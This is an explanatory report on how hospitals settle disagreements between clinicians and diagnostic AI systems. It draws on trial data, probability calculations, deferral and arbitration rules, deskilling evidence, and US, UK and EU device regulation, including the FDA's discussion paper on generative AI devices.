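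PROTEUS, a British randomised trial, tested EchoGo Pro, software that reads stress echocardiograms. These are ultrasound films of the heart at rest and under stress from exercise or a drug. If part of the heart wall moves abnormally under stress, a coronary artery may be narrowed. In the trial's AI arm, cardiologists also received a report from the software that rated the risk of severe coronary disease as high or low. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared the cardiologists' verdicts with the software's for 854 patients.

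| Cardiologist's reading | Software: high risk | Software: low risk | Software: scan rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 | 153 |
| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 | 691 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The two agreed in 512 of the 854 cases (60%), but the software had rejected 222 scans as unreadable. Where both gave a verdict, they agreed in 512 of 625 cases (82%). That is only about 8 percentage points better than chance. Because both gave most patients a negative verdict, they would have agreed about 74% of the time even if each had assigned its positive verdicts at random. Of the 151 patients who got a positive verdict from at least one of them, only 38 got one from both.

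Agreement doesn't show who was right. Medical Dialogues' *AI for heart scans may benefit decision making for less-experienced clinicians* reports that 34 of 49 referrals for coronary angiography were correct in the trial's AI arm, compared with 27 of 36 in the control arm. In the AI arm, 19 patients who should have been referred went on to have a cardiac event, compared with 22 in the control arm. The trial did not show that decisions made with the software were non-inferior. These counts cover everyone in each arm, so they can't show who was right in the 113 disputes.

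Scans that the software rejects need a separate rule. Cardiologists read 17% of them as positive, about the same share as among accepted scans (18%). A hospital that treated rejected scans as low risk would therefore miss many patients with signs of disease.

Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians and nine patients at two English hospitals that had tried the software (*Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, 2025). When the clinicians disagreed with the software, they followed their own reading. They recalled cases where the software had rated a patient low-risk and further tests found serious disease, but none where the software had found disease they had missed.

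That experience is weaker evidence than it seems. When the clinicians suspected disease despite a low-risk rating, they sent the patient for more tests, so they often learned that they had been right to overrule the rating. When they overruled a high-risk rating, they usually had no reason to order an angiogram, so they would learn of a mistake only if the patient later became ill. One patient asked whether the AI should be able to "force a review by someone else", which would partly correct this imbalance.

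Clinicians in another study followed the AI much more often. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors and ten residents to diagnose 100 pictures of eardrums, first without help and again three months later with the AI's answers. Of the 1,300 initial diagnoses, 499 differed from the AI's.

| | AI's answer accepted | Correct after accepting | Correct after rejecting |
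|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 | 48 of 50 | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 | 152 of 157 | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 | 179 of 188 | 8 of 48 |
| All | 395 of 499 (79.2%) | 379 of 395 (95.9%) | 33 of 104 (31.7%) |

In this study, junior residents' rejections of the AI's suggestions were a bigger problem than uncritical acceptance, which clinicians often worry about in beginners. Only one in six of those rejections led to a correct diagnosis. Across all 1,300 diagnoses, clinicians using the AI were right 90% of the time, while the AI alone diagnosed 95 of the 100 pictures correctly.

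With the AI's answers available, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's initial diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the AI can't have misled the clinician. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to the ordinary variation between two readings of the same picture. In the other 13 cases, the AI had disagreed with the initial diagnosis.

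The published counts imply that the clinician was initially right in 32 to 46 disputes with the AI. In 13 of these, or 28% to 41%, the clinician ended up with a wrong diagnosis. Those 13 errors are a small share of all 1,300 diagnoses, but in most of the 1,300 the clinician had no chance to abandon a correct answer because of a wrong one from the AI.

The study probably makes the AI look more useful than it would be in a clinic. Its only reference standard was agreement between two specialists. The researchers excluded pictures on which the two disagreed, which removed the hardest cases, and they also left out completely normal ears. Everyone worked without AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from three more months of practice or from remembering the pictures. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, which typically took three seconds each.

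### One disputed patient in numbers

Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients like the one being examined. The clinician has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and clears the patient. The system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and flags the patient. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to miss a case because the clinician missed it. The table shows the expected results for 20,000 such patients.

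| Clinician | System | With the disease | Without it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 720 | 95 | 88% |
| Flags | Clears | 80 | 855 | 9% |
| Clears | Flags | 180 | 1,805 | 9% |
| Clears | Clears | 20 | 16,245 | 0.1% |

The patient belongs in the third row, where 180 of 1,985 people have the disease. The same answer comes from multiplying the initial odds by how much each reading changes them:

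odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.20 / 0.95) × (0.90 / 0.10) = 0.0997,

which is a probability of 0.0997 / 1.0997, or 9.1%.

The clinician is therefore right in about 91% of these disputes, but that doesn't settle what to do. An action is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds

H / (H + B),

where H is the harm of acting on a patient without the disease and B is the benefit of acting on a patient who has it. With the 20-to-1 ratio from the earlier CT example, the threshold for a scan is 1/21, or about 5%. If a needless operation does as much harm as a necessary one does good, the threshold for surgery is 50%. At 9%, the patient should have the scan but not the operation.

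The scan can then settle the disagreement. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, a positive result raises the probability of disease to about 65%, which is above the threshold for surgery, and a negative result lowers it to 0.5%. On average, the hospital scans 11 disputed patients to find one with the disease. If the disease affected only 1% of patients, the probability after the same disagreement would be 1.9%, and the scan would not be worthwhile.

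Clinicians may not think about disputes this way. Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about AI tools in general, and asked how confident a cardiologist would have to be in an initial diagnosis to do nothing more after the AI contradicted it. When the AI had found coronary disease and the cardiologist had not, the average answer was 65%. Taken literally, this means doing nothing more about a 35% chance of coronary disease. The respondents may have meant confidence more loosely, since most also said they would usually order more tests, ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records.

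### When the errors are correlated

Clinicians and systems often have trouble with the same images. Both can miss a very small pneumothorax or mistake a skin fold for one. The next table leaves the sensitivity and specificity of both unchanged but varies how often their errors coincide. It covers only patients whom the system flags and the clinician clears.

| Errors | With the disease | Without it | Probability of disease |
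|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 180 | 1,805 | 9.1% |
| Both miss 80 cases instead of 20 | 120 | 1,805 | 6.2% |
| Both wrongly flag 760 patients instead of 95 | 180 | 1,140 | 13.6% |
| Both of these changes | 120 | 1,140 | 9.5% |

When the system and the clinician tend to make the same errors, the system's flag on an image she cleared can be either more or less credible. If they tend to miss the same cases, the flag is less informative because the system catches fewer of the cases she overlooked. The flag is more likely to be right if they tend to raise the same false alarms, because most of the system's false alarms are then on images she would also have flagged.

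The hospital can estimate the probability of disease from past disagreements, without knowing how the system's errors and the clinician's are related. If nine of the last 100 patients whom only the system flagged turned out to have the disease, the probability is about 9%. With 100 cases the uncertainty is wide, roughly 5% to 16%. The count works only if the hospital finds out the true diagnosis both when the clinician overruled the system and when she acted on the flag. The hospital has to restart the count after an update that changes which patients the system flags.

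### Rules for settling a dispute

| Rule | Main cost | Typical error | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides | No extra work | Dismissing a correct flag | The clinician knows something important that the system doesn't |
| System decides | Little staff time | A mistake that nobody questions | A narrow task on which local tests show the system is clearly better |
| Either can trigger action | Many more follow-up tests | False alarms | A dangerous disease with a safe next test |
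| Third reader arbitrates | A specialist's time, and delay | Siding with the answer the reader already knows | Screening and other work that can wait |
| Further test | Money, delay and sometimes radiation | Harm from needless tests and incidental findings | A test much more accurate than either reading |
| Deferral by confidence | Confirmed local cases to set it up | Cases that the system gets wrong with high confidence | High-volume image screening |
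| Patient chooses | Time to explain | A choice based on a badly explained risk | A probability near the threshold, with more than one reasonable option |

We can compare some of these rules using the same 20,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease. We assume that the third reader is as accurate as the clinician, that the further test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and that all errors are independent.

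| Rule | Missed cases | False alarms | Disputes needing more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides | 200 | 950 | 0 |
| System decides | 100 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Either can trigger action | 20 | 2,755 | 0 |
| Third reader arbitrates | 72 | 228 | 2,920 |
| Further test | 33 | 228 | 2,920 |

Arbitration, in which another reader settles the dispute, produces fewer errors of both kinds than letting either side decide. A real hospital would gain less because disputed images are harder than average, and a third radiologist may make the same mistake as the first. None of the rules helps the 20 patients whom both the clinician and the system miss, because no dispute arises.

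In PROTEUS, counting a patient as positive if either the cardiologist or the software did would have raised positives from 153 to 189. Nobody knows how many of the 36 extra patients had coronary disease. Under a milder version of this rule, a single flag triggers a review instead of treatment, as in the ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) also describes using AI as an additional reader after the usual two.

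The AI can also replace one of the two human readers, with another person settling disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this on photographs of the back of the eye and found that it substantially reduced the human workload compared with two human readers, with comparable accuracy in selected settings.

### What the arbitrator should see

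A second reader who knows that a senior colleague said no and the software said yes may judge them instead of the image. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking the second reader only whether the patient has the condition, without revealing either answer. But if the hospital sends only disputed cases, the reader still knows that each one is disputed. Mixing in some undisputed cases would hide this, but the reader would have more cases to read.

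Sanchez and colleagues based their proposal on chest X-rays from 9,775 patients at a hospital in Vietnam, where radiologists used an AI tool called DrAid. For each possible finding, such as a fracture or a pneumothorax, they compared the tool's output with the radiologist's final report. The paper's text gives an average disagreement rate of 6.5%, but the figures in its table average 5.3%. Both rates are low partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays. One radiologist labelled over 99% of the images, and the researchers had no independent diagnosis, so the data can't show whether the tool or the radiologist was right.

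They then designed a pipeline that predicts where the radiologist and the tool will disagree. If it predicts disagreement about an urgent finding, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report. It lists less urgent findings for a quick check. It automatically adds findings to the report if the tool detects them and the radiologist will probably accept them, and the radiologist can remove them. If the radiologist rejects a trustworthy output about an urgent finding, the pipeline requests a second opinion.

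In a simulation, sending every disagreement about an urgent finding to a second reader raised the radiologists' workload by about 7% compared with an ordinary AI display. Sending 5% of them reduced it by about 5%, because the rest of the pipeline saved time. The result depended heavily on how often the pipeline wrongly predicted disagreement. When it did so in 1% of cases where the AI and radiologist agreed, the workload fell by almost 10%, but at 10% it rose by 12%. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated how much effort each step takes instead of timing anyone, and used random draws in place of working models of disagreement and trustworthiness. The simulation suggests that the workload from second readings may be manageable, but it didn't test whether they make reports more accurate.

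### Deferral by confidence

Before any dispute arises, a hospital can also decide who should read a scan. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a program that uses a diagnostic system's score to decide whether to accept the system's answer or pass the case to clinicians. CoDoC doesn't need access to the system's parameters.

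To set up CoDoC, a hospital needs past cases with the system's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the system or the clinicians are more likely to be right. For example, the system might do better below 0.2 and above 0.9, while clinicians do better in between. New cases that score between 0.2 and 0.9 would then go to clinicians, and the system would decide the rest. Since there may be few confirmed cases near any one score, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The hospital can also choose how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity.

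The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England. British screening uses two readers and, if necessary, an arbitrator. With one setting, CoDoC raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%, while specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. With another, specificity rose to 96.9% and sensitivity was 68.3%. The paper's summary describes the second result as 25% fewer false positives, but the rounded figures in its table show a drop from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, or about a fifth. CoDoC also saved about 1.4 human readings per woman.

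It was less successful with chest X-rays for tuberculosis, improving specificity for only three of five commercial systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have achieved a significant improvement. If a system's confidence scores are as high when it is wrong as when it is right, they can't be used to identify the cases that need a clinician.

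The main danger is that no clinician reads the cases CoDoC leaves to the system, so a confident error goes unnoticed. An update can also change what a score of 0.9 means, in which case the hospital has to reset the limits using new confirmed cases. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, said its researchers had explored it in hypothetical medical settings. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a later deferral system for staging liver disease reduced the need for radiologists to read scans by 74% to 92%, but says it is unclear when relying on AI alone is safe.

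### When the patient should choose

A patient can decide what to do about a 9% chance of disease, but it makes little sense to ask her to pick between the clinician and the system, because she can't judge whether a faint line on an X-ray is a skin fold. One patient may want a scan today, while another would rather avoid the radiation and come back if the symptoms get worse. The clinician should explain the probability and the options along with the software's disagreement, since hearing only "the computer thinks you may have it" could frighten someone into a test she would otherwise refuse.

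### Reading first, then seeing the output

The calculation for the disputed patient assumed that the clinician had reached her own conclusion. If she sees the flag first, automation bias may lead her to report what the system found. Their agreement then adds little evidence, and the record doesn't show what she would have decided alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and AI to work together on diagnosis, also discusses anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees biases their later judgements toward it.

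Many clinicians already prefer to decide first. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma. Experienced ones typically relied on their own judgement and used AI to confirm a decision, or occasionally as a second opinion when they were undecided. The interviewees also said that beginners may gain the most from an AI that guides them from the start, but are the least able to recognise its errors.

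Deciding before seeing the AI's output can make clinicians too reluctant to change their minds, and showing them the output achieves nothing if they never do. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, had 12 specialist radiographers diagnose X-rays of arms and hands before showing them the AI's heat maps and verdicts. The radiographers almost never said they would change their decision. They had limited reason to, because the AI's verdict matched theirs in 26 of 30 examinations, and the researchers treated the radiographers' majority view as the correct answer.

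A hospital can get most of the benefit of both approaches by recording the clinician's reading before showing them the AI's output, then requiring a second look if the two disagree. This isn't possible with some products, such as software that moves urgent scans up the queue, because the radiologist learns the result before opening the image. The hospital could instead have radiologists read a random sample of scans outside the queue system, without knowing the software's result, provided this doesn't delay urgent cases.

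### Whether clinicians lose their skill

A clinician can correct a system's errors only if she can still diagnose without it. The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose this skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a Polish study by Budzyn and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced the software. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to about 22%. The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

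A Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
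|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the software was removed differed significantly from those before they had it. The software helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but they neither kept a clear benefit nor became worse than before.

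The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies after the software was gone. Doctors who use AI for ten years, or who have never worked without it, might also be affected differently. Together, the two studies justify checking for a loss of skill but not assuming one. With little extra work, the hospital can check by recording clinicians' readings before they see the output and comparing their unaided accuracy from year to year.

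### Emergencies

In an emergency, delay may do more harm than a needless test or a reversible treatment. If a patient is struggling to breathe and the only available specialist is 40 minutes away, arbitration would come too late. The doctor should treat the patient's condition and take the safest step that doesn't depend on who is right, such as giving oxygen or repeating the scan at the bedside. Someone can settle the disagreement later, while there is still time to change the treatment.

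Emergency departments also have to limit how often software interrupts. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, fragment doctors' work and lead to errors. The software should therefore interrupt only when a condition could harm the patient within minutes or hours. Other disagreements can wait until the doctor finishes the report.

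Some AI reports arrive after the clinician has made a decision. Clinicians told Baillie and colleagues that the EchoGo Pro report took 20 minutes or more, by which time many patients would have been on their way home. A hospital that uses such a system has to decide who reads late reports and which disagreements justify calling the patient back.

### A protocol and its record

A hospital could combine these rules as follows, starting with the decisions it has to make before launch.

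1. For each finding, set the probability that justifies a further test and the probability that justifies treatment. Name the third reader, a time limit and a default action if nobody is available.
2. Have the clinician record a reading, and how sure she is of it, before the output appears.
3. Show the output, and check that it belongs to the right patient and that the patient falls within the system's intended use. Treat a rejected scan as having no result.
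4. If the two disagree, have the clinician look again at the disputed finding and note any evidence that the system lacked. She may change her reading, but the software keeps the original.
5. If they still disagree, estimate the probability of disease from past disputes of the same kind, adjusted for any strong new evidence, and compare it with the thresholds.
6. If the probability is too low for a test, the clinician's reading stands. If it justifies a test but not treatment, order the test, or ask the third reader first if the test is risky or expensive.
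7. Explain the options to the patient when more than one is reasonable.
8. Find out the true diagnosis and tell everyone who gave a reading.

The hospital needs the usual record of inputs and AI version for every output. When a clinician disputes an output, it needs a few more entries, shown here for an invented pneumothorax case.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| First reading | No pneumothorax, 90% sure, 14:02 |
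| Output | Flagged, score 0.71, version 4.2, shown at 14:03 |
| Second look | Line is probably a skin fold, reading unchanged, 14:05 |
| Probability and threshold | 9% from past disputes, above the 5% threshold for a scan |
| Third reader | Not needed |
| Action | CT ordered at 14:08 after discussion with the patient |
| True diagnosis | No pneumothorax on CT, 15:10 |

From these entries, an auditor can count how often clinicians changed a wrong reading to a right one, and how often they did the reverse. The auditor should divide the second count by the number of disputes in which the clinician was initially right, as in the ear study, because dividing by all cases would make the problem look tiny. If the hospital learned the correct diagnosis in only 170 of 200 disputes, and the clinician had dismissed a flag in the other 30, the missing diagnoses may make her record look better than it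 is.

Cases that both the clinician and the system missed never enter this record, so the hospital still needs its random checks of cleared patients.

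## What regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union require

Hospitals that record clinicians' disagreements with a diagnostic system do so largely by choice. Device law places most duties on the manufacturer, and much of what regulators have published about AI is non-binding guidance or proposals. The table covers only binding law, for software such as the pneumothorax classifier. The European entries with a date come from the AI Act, a general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024. The British column leaves out Northern Ireland, which follows EU device rules.

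| Question | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a device? | Software meant for diagnosis, except some decision support that a professional can check | Software meant for diagnosis | Software meant for diagnosis |
| Who approves a change? | The FDA, if the change is significant and outside an authorised plan | An approved body, except in the lowest risk class | A notified body, except in the lowest risk class |
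| Who must monitor? | The manufacturer; hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and hospitals too from August 2028 |
| What must someone log? | No general rule for individual outputs | No general rule for individual outputs | Events during use, for at least six months, from August 2028 |
| What human oversight must there be? | Whatever the authorised use specifies | Whatever the intended use specifies | Trained overseers who can override the system, from August 2028 |

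### American law now

Under US law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as notes or guidelines, and it must make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis of each one independently. The pneumothorax classifier fails the first condition because it analyses X-rays. A language model that suggests diagnoses from written notes might meet all four.

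The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that factors in the guidance include whether software supports or replaces a professional's judgement and whether the professional can check the basis for a recommendation. A doctor using a language model can check the guideline it cites but not whether the model relied on that guideline.

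Companies first judge for themselves whether they need to file anything. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which in 2024 gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature didn't need a submission. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to clarify or remove related guidance that allows wellness apps that are not devices to recommend seeing a healthcare provider. Products outside device law are harder to audit because no regulator has reviewed their intended use or accuracy.

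Manufacturers also make the initial decision about whether a change is significant enough to need a new filing, unless a change control plan already covers it. After release, they must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused and tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. These duties help little if nobody notices that a classifier's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%.

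The FDA's quality rules have a similar gap. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the rules require new verification when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative system's performance can drift without any discrete change. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices doesn't close the gap. One group quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, complained that the guidance "encourages, but does not require, post-market monitoring" and doesn't clearly outline third-party audits.

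### A grid for the risks of generative AI

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 contains 26 questions about how to regulate generative devices. It is an early request for opinions, and the FDA states that the paper doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

The paper proposes judging a software function's risk on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, which Lenz divides into four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. Estimating a patient's risk of a future heart problem is non-directive, while telling a patient to go to an emergency department is action-directing. Software that ordered a CT scan would be at the third level if a doctor could cancel the order, and at the fourth if nobody supervised it. The second axis is the harm that would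 follow from relying on a wrong output, ranging from limited to severe.

Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, which considers how likely and how severe a harm is. The comparison is only partly apt, because independence affects whether someone will catch an error but not how often the software makes one. If a supervised tool is wrong in 4% of cases and doctors catch half of its errors, 2% of patients get a wrong answer. An autonomous tool that is wrong in 1% of cases gives fewer patients a wrong answer, although it sits further along the independence axis. The grid can help regulators decide how much evidence to demand, but they need testing to find out which tool is safer.

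Some functions are hard to classify. A chatbot may start by giving general information and, ten messages later, tell the patient what to do. A tool that advises people whether to seek care can cause harm by sending them too late or by sending too many. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognise an unreliable answer. It asks a similar question about generalists and specialists.

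Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three larger gaps in the FDA's paper. The FDA doesn't explain which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, which range from low to high risk. A manufacturer could therefore place its product on the grid and still not know what to file.

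The paper also drops the FDA's earlier distinction between "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms (Mondaq, *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, 2026). This makes some sense, since a generative device can change without retraining. But an auditor still has to find out whether the device's parameters can change between releases.

### Licensing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment of generative devices before sale, inspired by how doctors are assessed. It has traditionally relied on extensive testing across a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it suggests in the paper that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Medical schools and licensing boards test a sample of doctors' knowledge and reasoning rather than every situation they may meet, and senior doctors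 supervise them at first.

The assessment would have two stages. The first, benchmarking, would use reusable tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, safe behaviour and communication, and of how well these carry over to new situations. The second, clinical confirmation, would show that the device works with real or realistic patients. The options include tests on past patients' data, silent trials (also called "shadow deployment"), conversations with actors playing patients, judgement by clinicians, and prospective studies. According to Mondaq, the manufacturer would choose a method suited to the device's risk and justify the choice. The FDA is also considering letting qualified independent organisations maintain the test data or carry out parts of the assessment.

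*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the paper cites two recent studies in which researchers call generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device framework. These researchers would go further and propose a system modelled on medical careers, with licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

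The comparison with doctors supports testing a sample of tasks and supervising a new product closely, but it gives less reason to trust the test results. An examiner can infer a good deal from a young doctor's answers, because people who can explain a collapsed lung can usually recognise a broken rib. But language models can fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones, and they may have seen the examination questions during training.

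Testing a sample of cases also reveals little about rare errors. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 cases, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could be as high as 1% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). At 10,000 consultations a month, that would be 100 dangerous mistakes a month. A single doctor with the same error rate would see far fewer patients. Her colleagues would also make different mistakes, whereas every copy of the model can repeat the same one.

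A licence would also have to cover only one version of the system and lapse when anyone significantly changes the model, prompt or database. A supplier can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor changes gradually over a career. Without those limits, the public would be relying on an examination that a different system had passed.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it could suggest that the software has general abilities like a person's. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, with a statement of where the system performs reliably and where it doesn't. This is good advice whatever the assessment is called, because an auditor can check performance on specific tasks but not general competence.

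Lenz doubts that the new terms add much, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation amount to what device engineers already call verification and validation. She adds that acceptance criteria should follow from a specification of what the device is supposed to do, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary.

### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when authorising a generative AI device if monitoring afterwards were stronger. The manufacturer might then repeat benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, or watch for falling performance.

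Patients would benefit from earlier access to a good product, but they would also bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. Whether earlier access is reasonable depends on how quickly monitoring can detect a failure, and a single hospital could need more than a year to do so. It therefore makes sense only if the manufacturer collects confirmed diagnoses from many hospitals from the first day and the regulator can restrict the product soon after a bad result. Repeating the original benchmarks can't replace this monitoring, because they would not reveal a change in the patients.

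In practice, the FDA may be reluctant to let postmarket data fill gaps in the evidence. Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance already allows this for some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has rarely accepted it.

The FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to a device already in use, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation in advance, with change control plans as one option between them. It separately asks how manufacturers should detect changes made by the supplier of the underlying model, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests voluntary "master files", in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. Device manufacturers could then refer to the master file in their own submissions. This would help the FDA's reviewers, but it wouldn't alert hospitals when a supplier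 changed its model.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Cognita Chest X-Ray received it in March, and Aidoc announced it for First Read in June. The status speeds up development and review but doesn't allow the products to be sold.

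Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", some of it broad and some on narrower topics. That guidance could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on adaptive AI in 2019 and key guidance only years later, although it had begun authorising change control plans by 2020.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA could do without Congress. According to Mondaq's article on the paper's terminology, new legislation is almost certainly necessary. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes and that only those for monitoring may need new powers. Her view seems more plausible, since the FDA already asks for laboratory and clinical evidence but has no general rule requiring manufacturers to keep proving a device's accuracy.

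Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a draft bill called the PATIENT AI Act. It would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis and would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under the federal office for health information technology (ExecutiveGov, *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, 2026). The draft is open for comment until 1 December and has no legal force.

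### Who should be responsible, according to the comments

The FDA's paper had received more than 500 comments by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters.

Groups representing providers want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argue that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is convincing for faults in the model, which a hospital can't inspect, but less so for faults that arise in one hospital. A manufacturer can't see that a new scanner has changed the images, or that a patient the software cleared came back with a collapsed lung, unless the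 hospital shares that information.

The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, accepts the two axes, but not as a new way to classify devices. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise describe similar products differently. It also warns that with sharp boundaries, a small change in wording can bring a much larger burden, and companies design products to stay just below the boundary. It opposes treating all software for patients as riskier, since a tool that lists questions for the next appointment poses a very different risk from one that tells a patient to change a dose today.

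The positions resemble those in an earlier consultation, in which the FDA asked how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked for risk-based standards that would require vendors and developers to evaluate devices after deployment. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* (RAPS) reports that device companies wanted the FDA to rely on the controls it already has. Patients wanted stronger reporting, according to MedTech Dive. Each professional group thus wanted the work to fall on someone else or stay as it was, which doesn't make their arguments wrong but helps explain why hospitals' duties remain so vague.

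### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Most of these rules are written for companies that sell software, but large hospitals also build their own, as Mayo Clinic did with the 17 imaging algorithms it monitors. In an opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

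There is a good case for separate rules for academic hospitals that build their own models. Such a hospital has its patients' diagnoses, can inspect the model, and can correct a fault without waiting for a supplier. The cost of a full FDA filing might also stop it from building a useful tool for a few hundred patients. However, a hospital that audits its own model has the same conflict of interest as a manufacturer. Its researchers may have built careers on the model, and its managers may have paid for it. A separate framework would need an outside reviewer at least for high-risk uses, and it would have to specify what happens when another hospital wants a copy, because the model may be less accurate there.

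Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own devices without meeting most of the usual requirements. The institution must work under a quality management system, review its experience with the device, and explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity.

### The United Kingdom

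Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and derive from older European directives. They put some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products meet the rules. In higher classes, an approved body (an independent organisation designated by the regulator) must assess the product, and the manufacturer must tell that body about substantial changes.

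Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to run a surveillance system for each device, follow a written plan, and report serious incidents to the UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within fixed deadlines. The rules cover all devices and don't specify how to measure the accuracy of AI.

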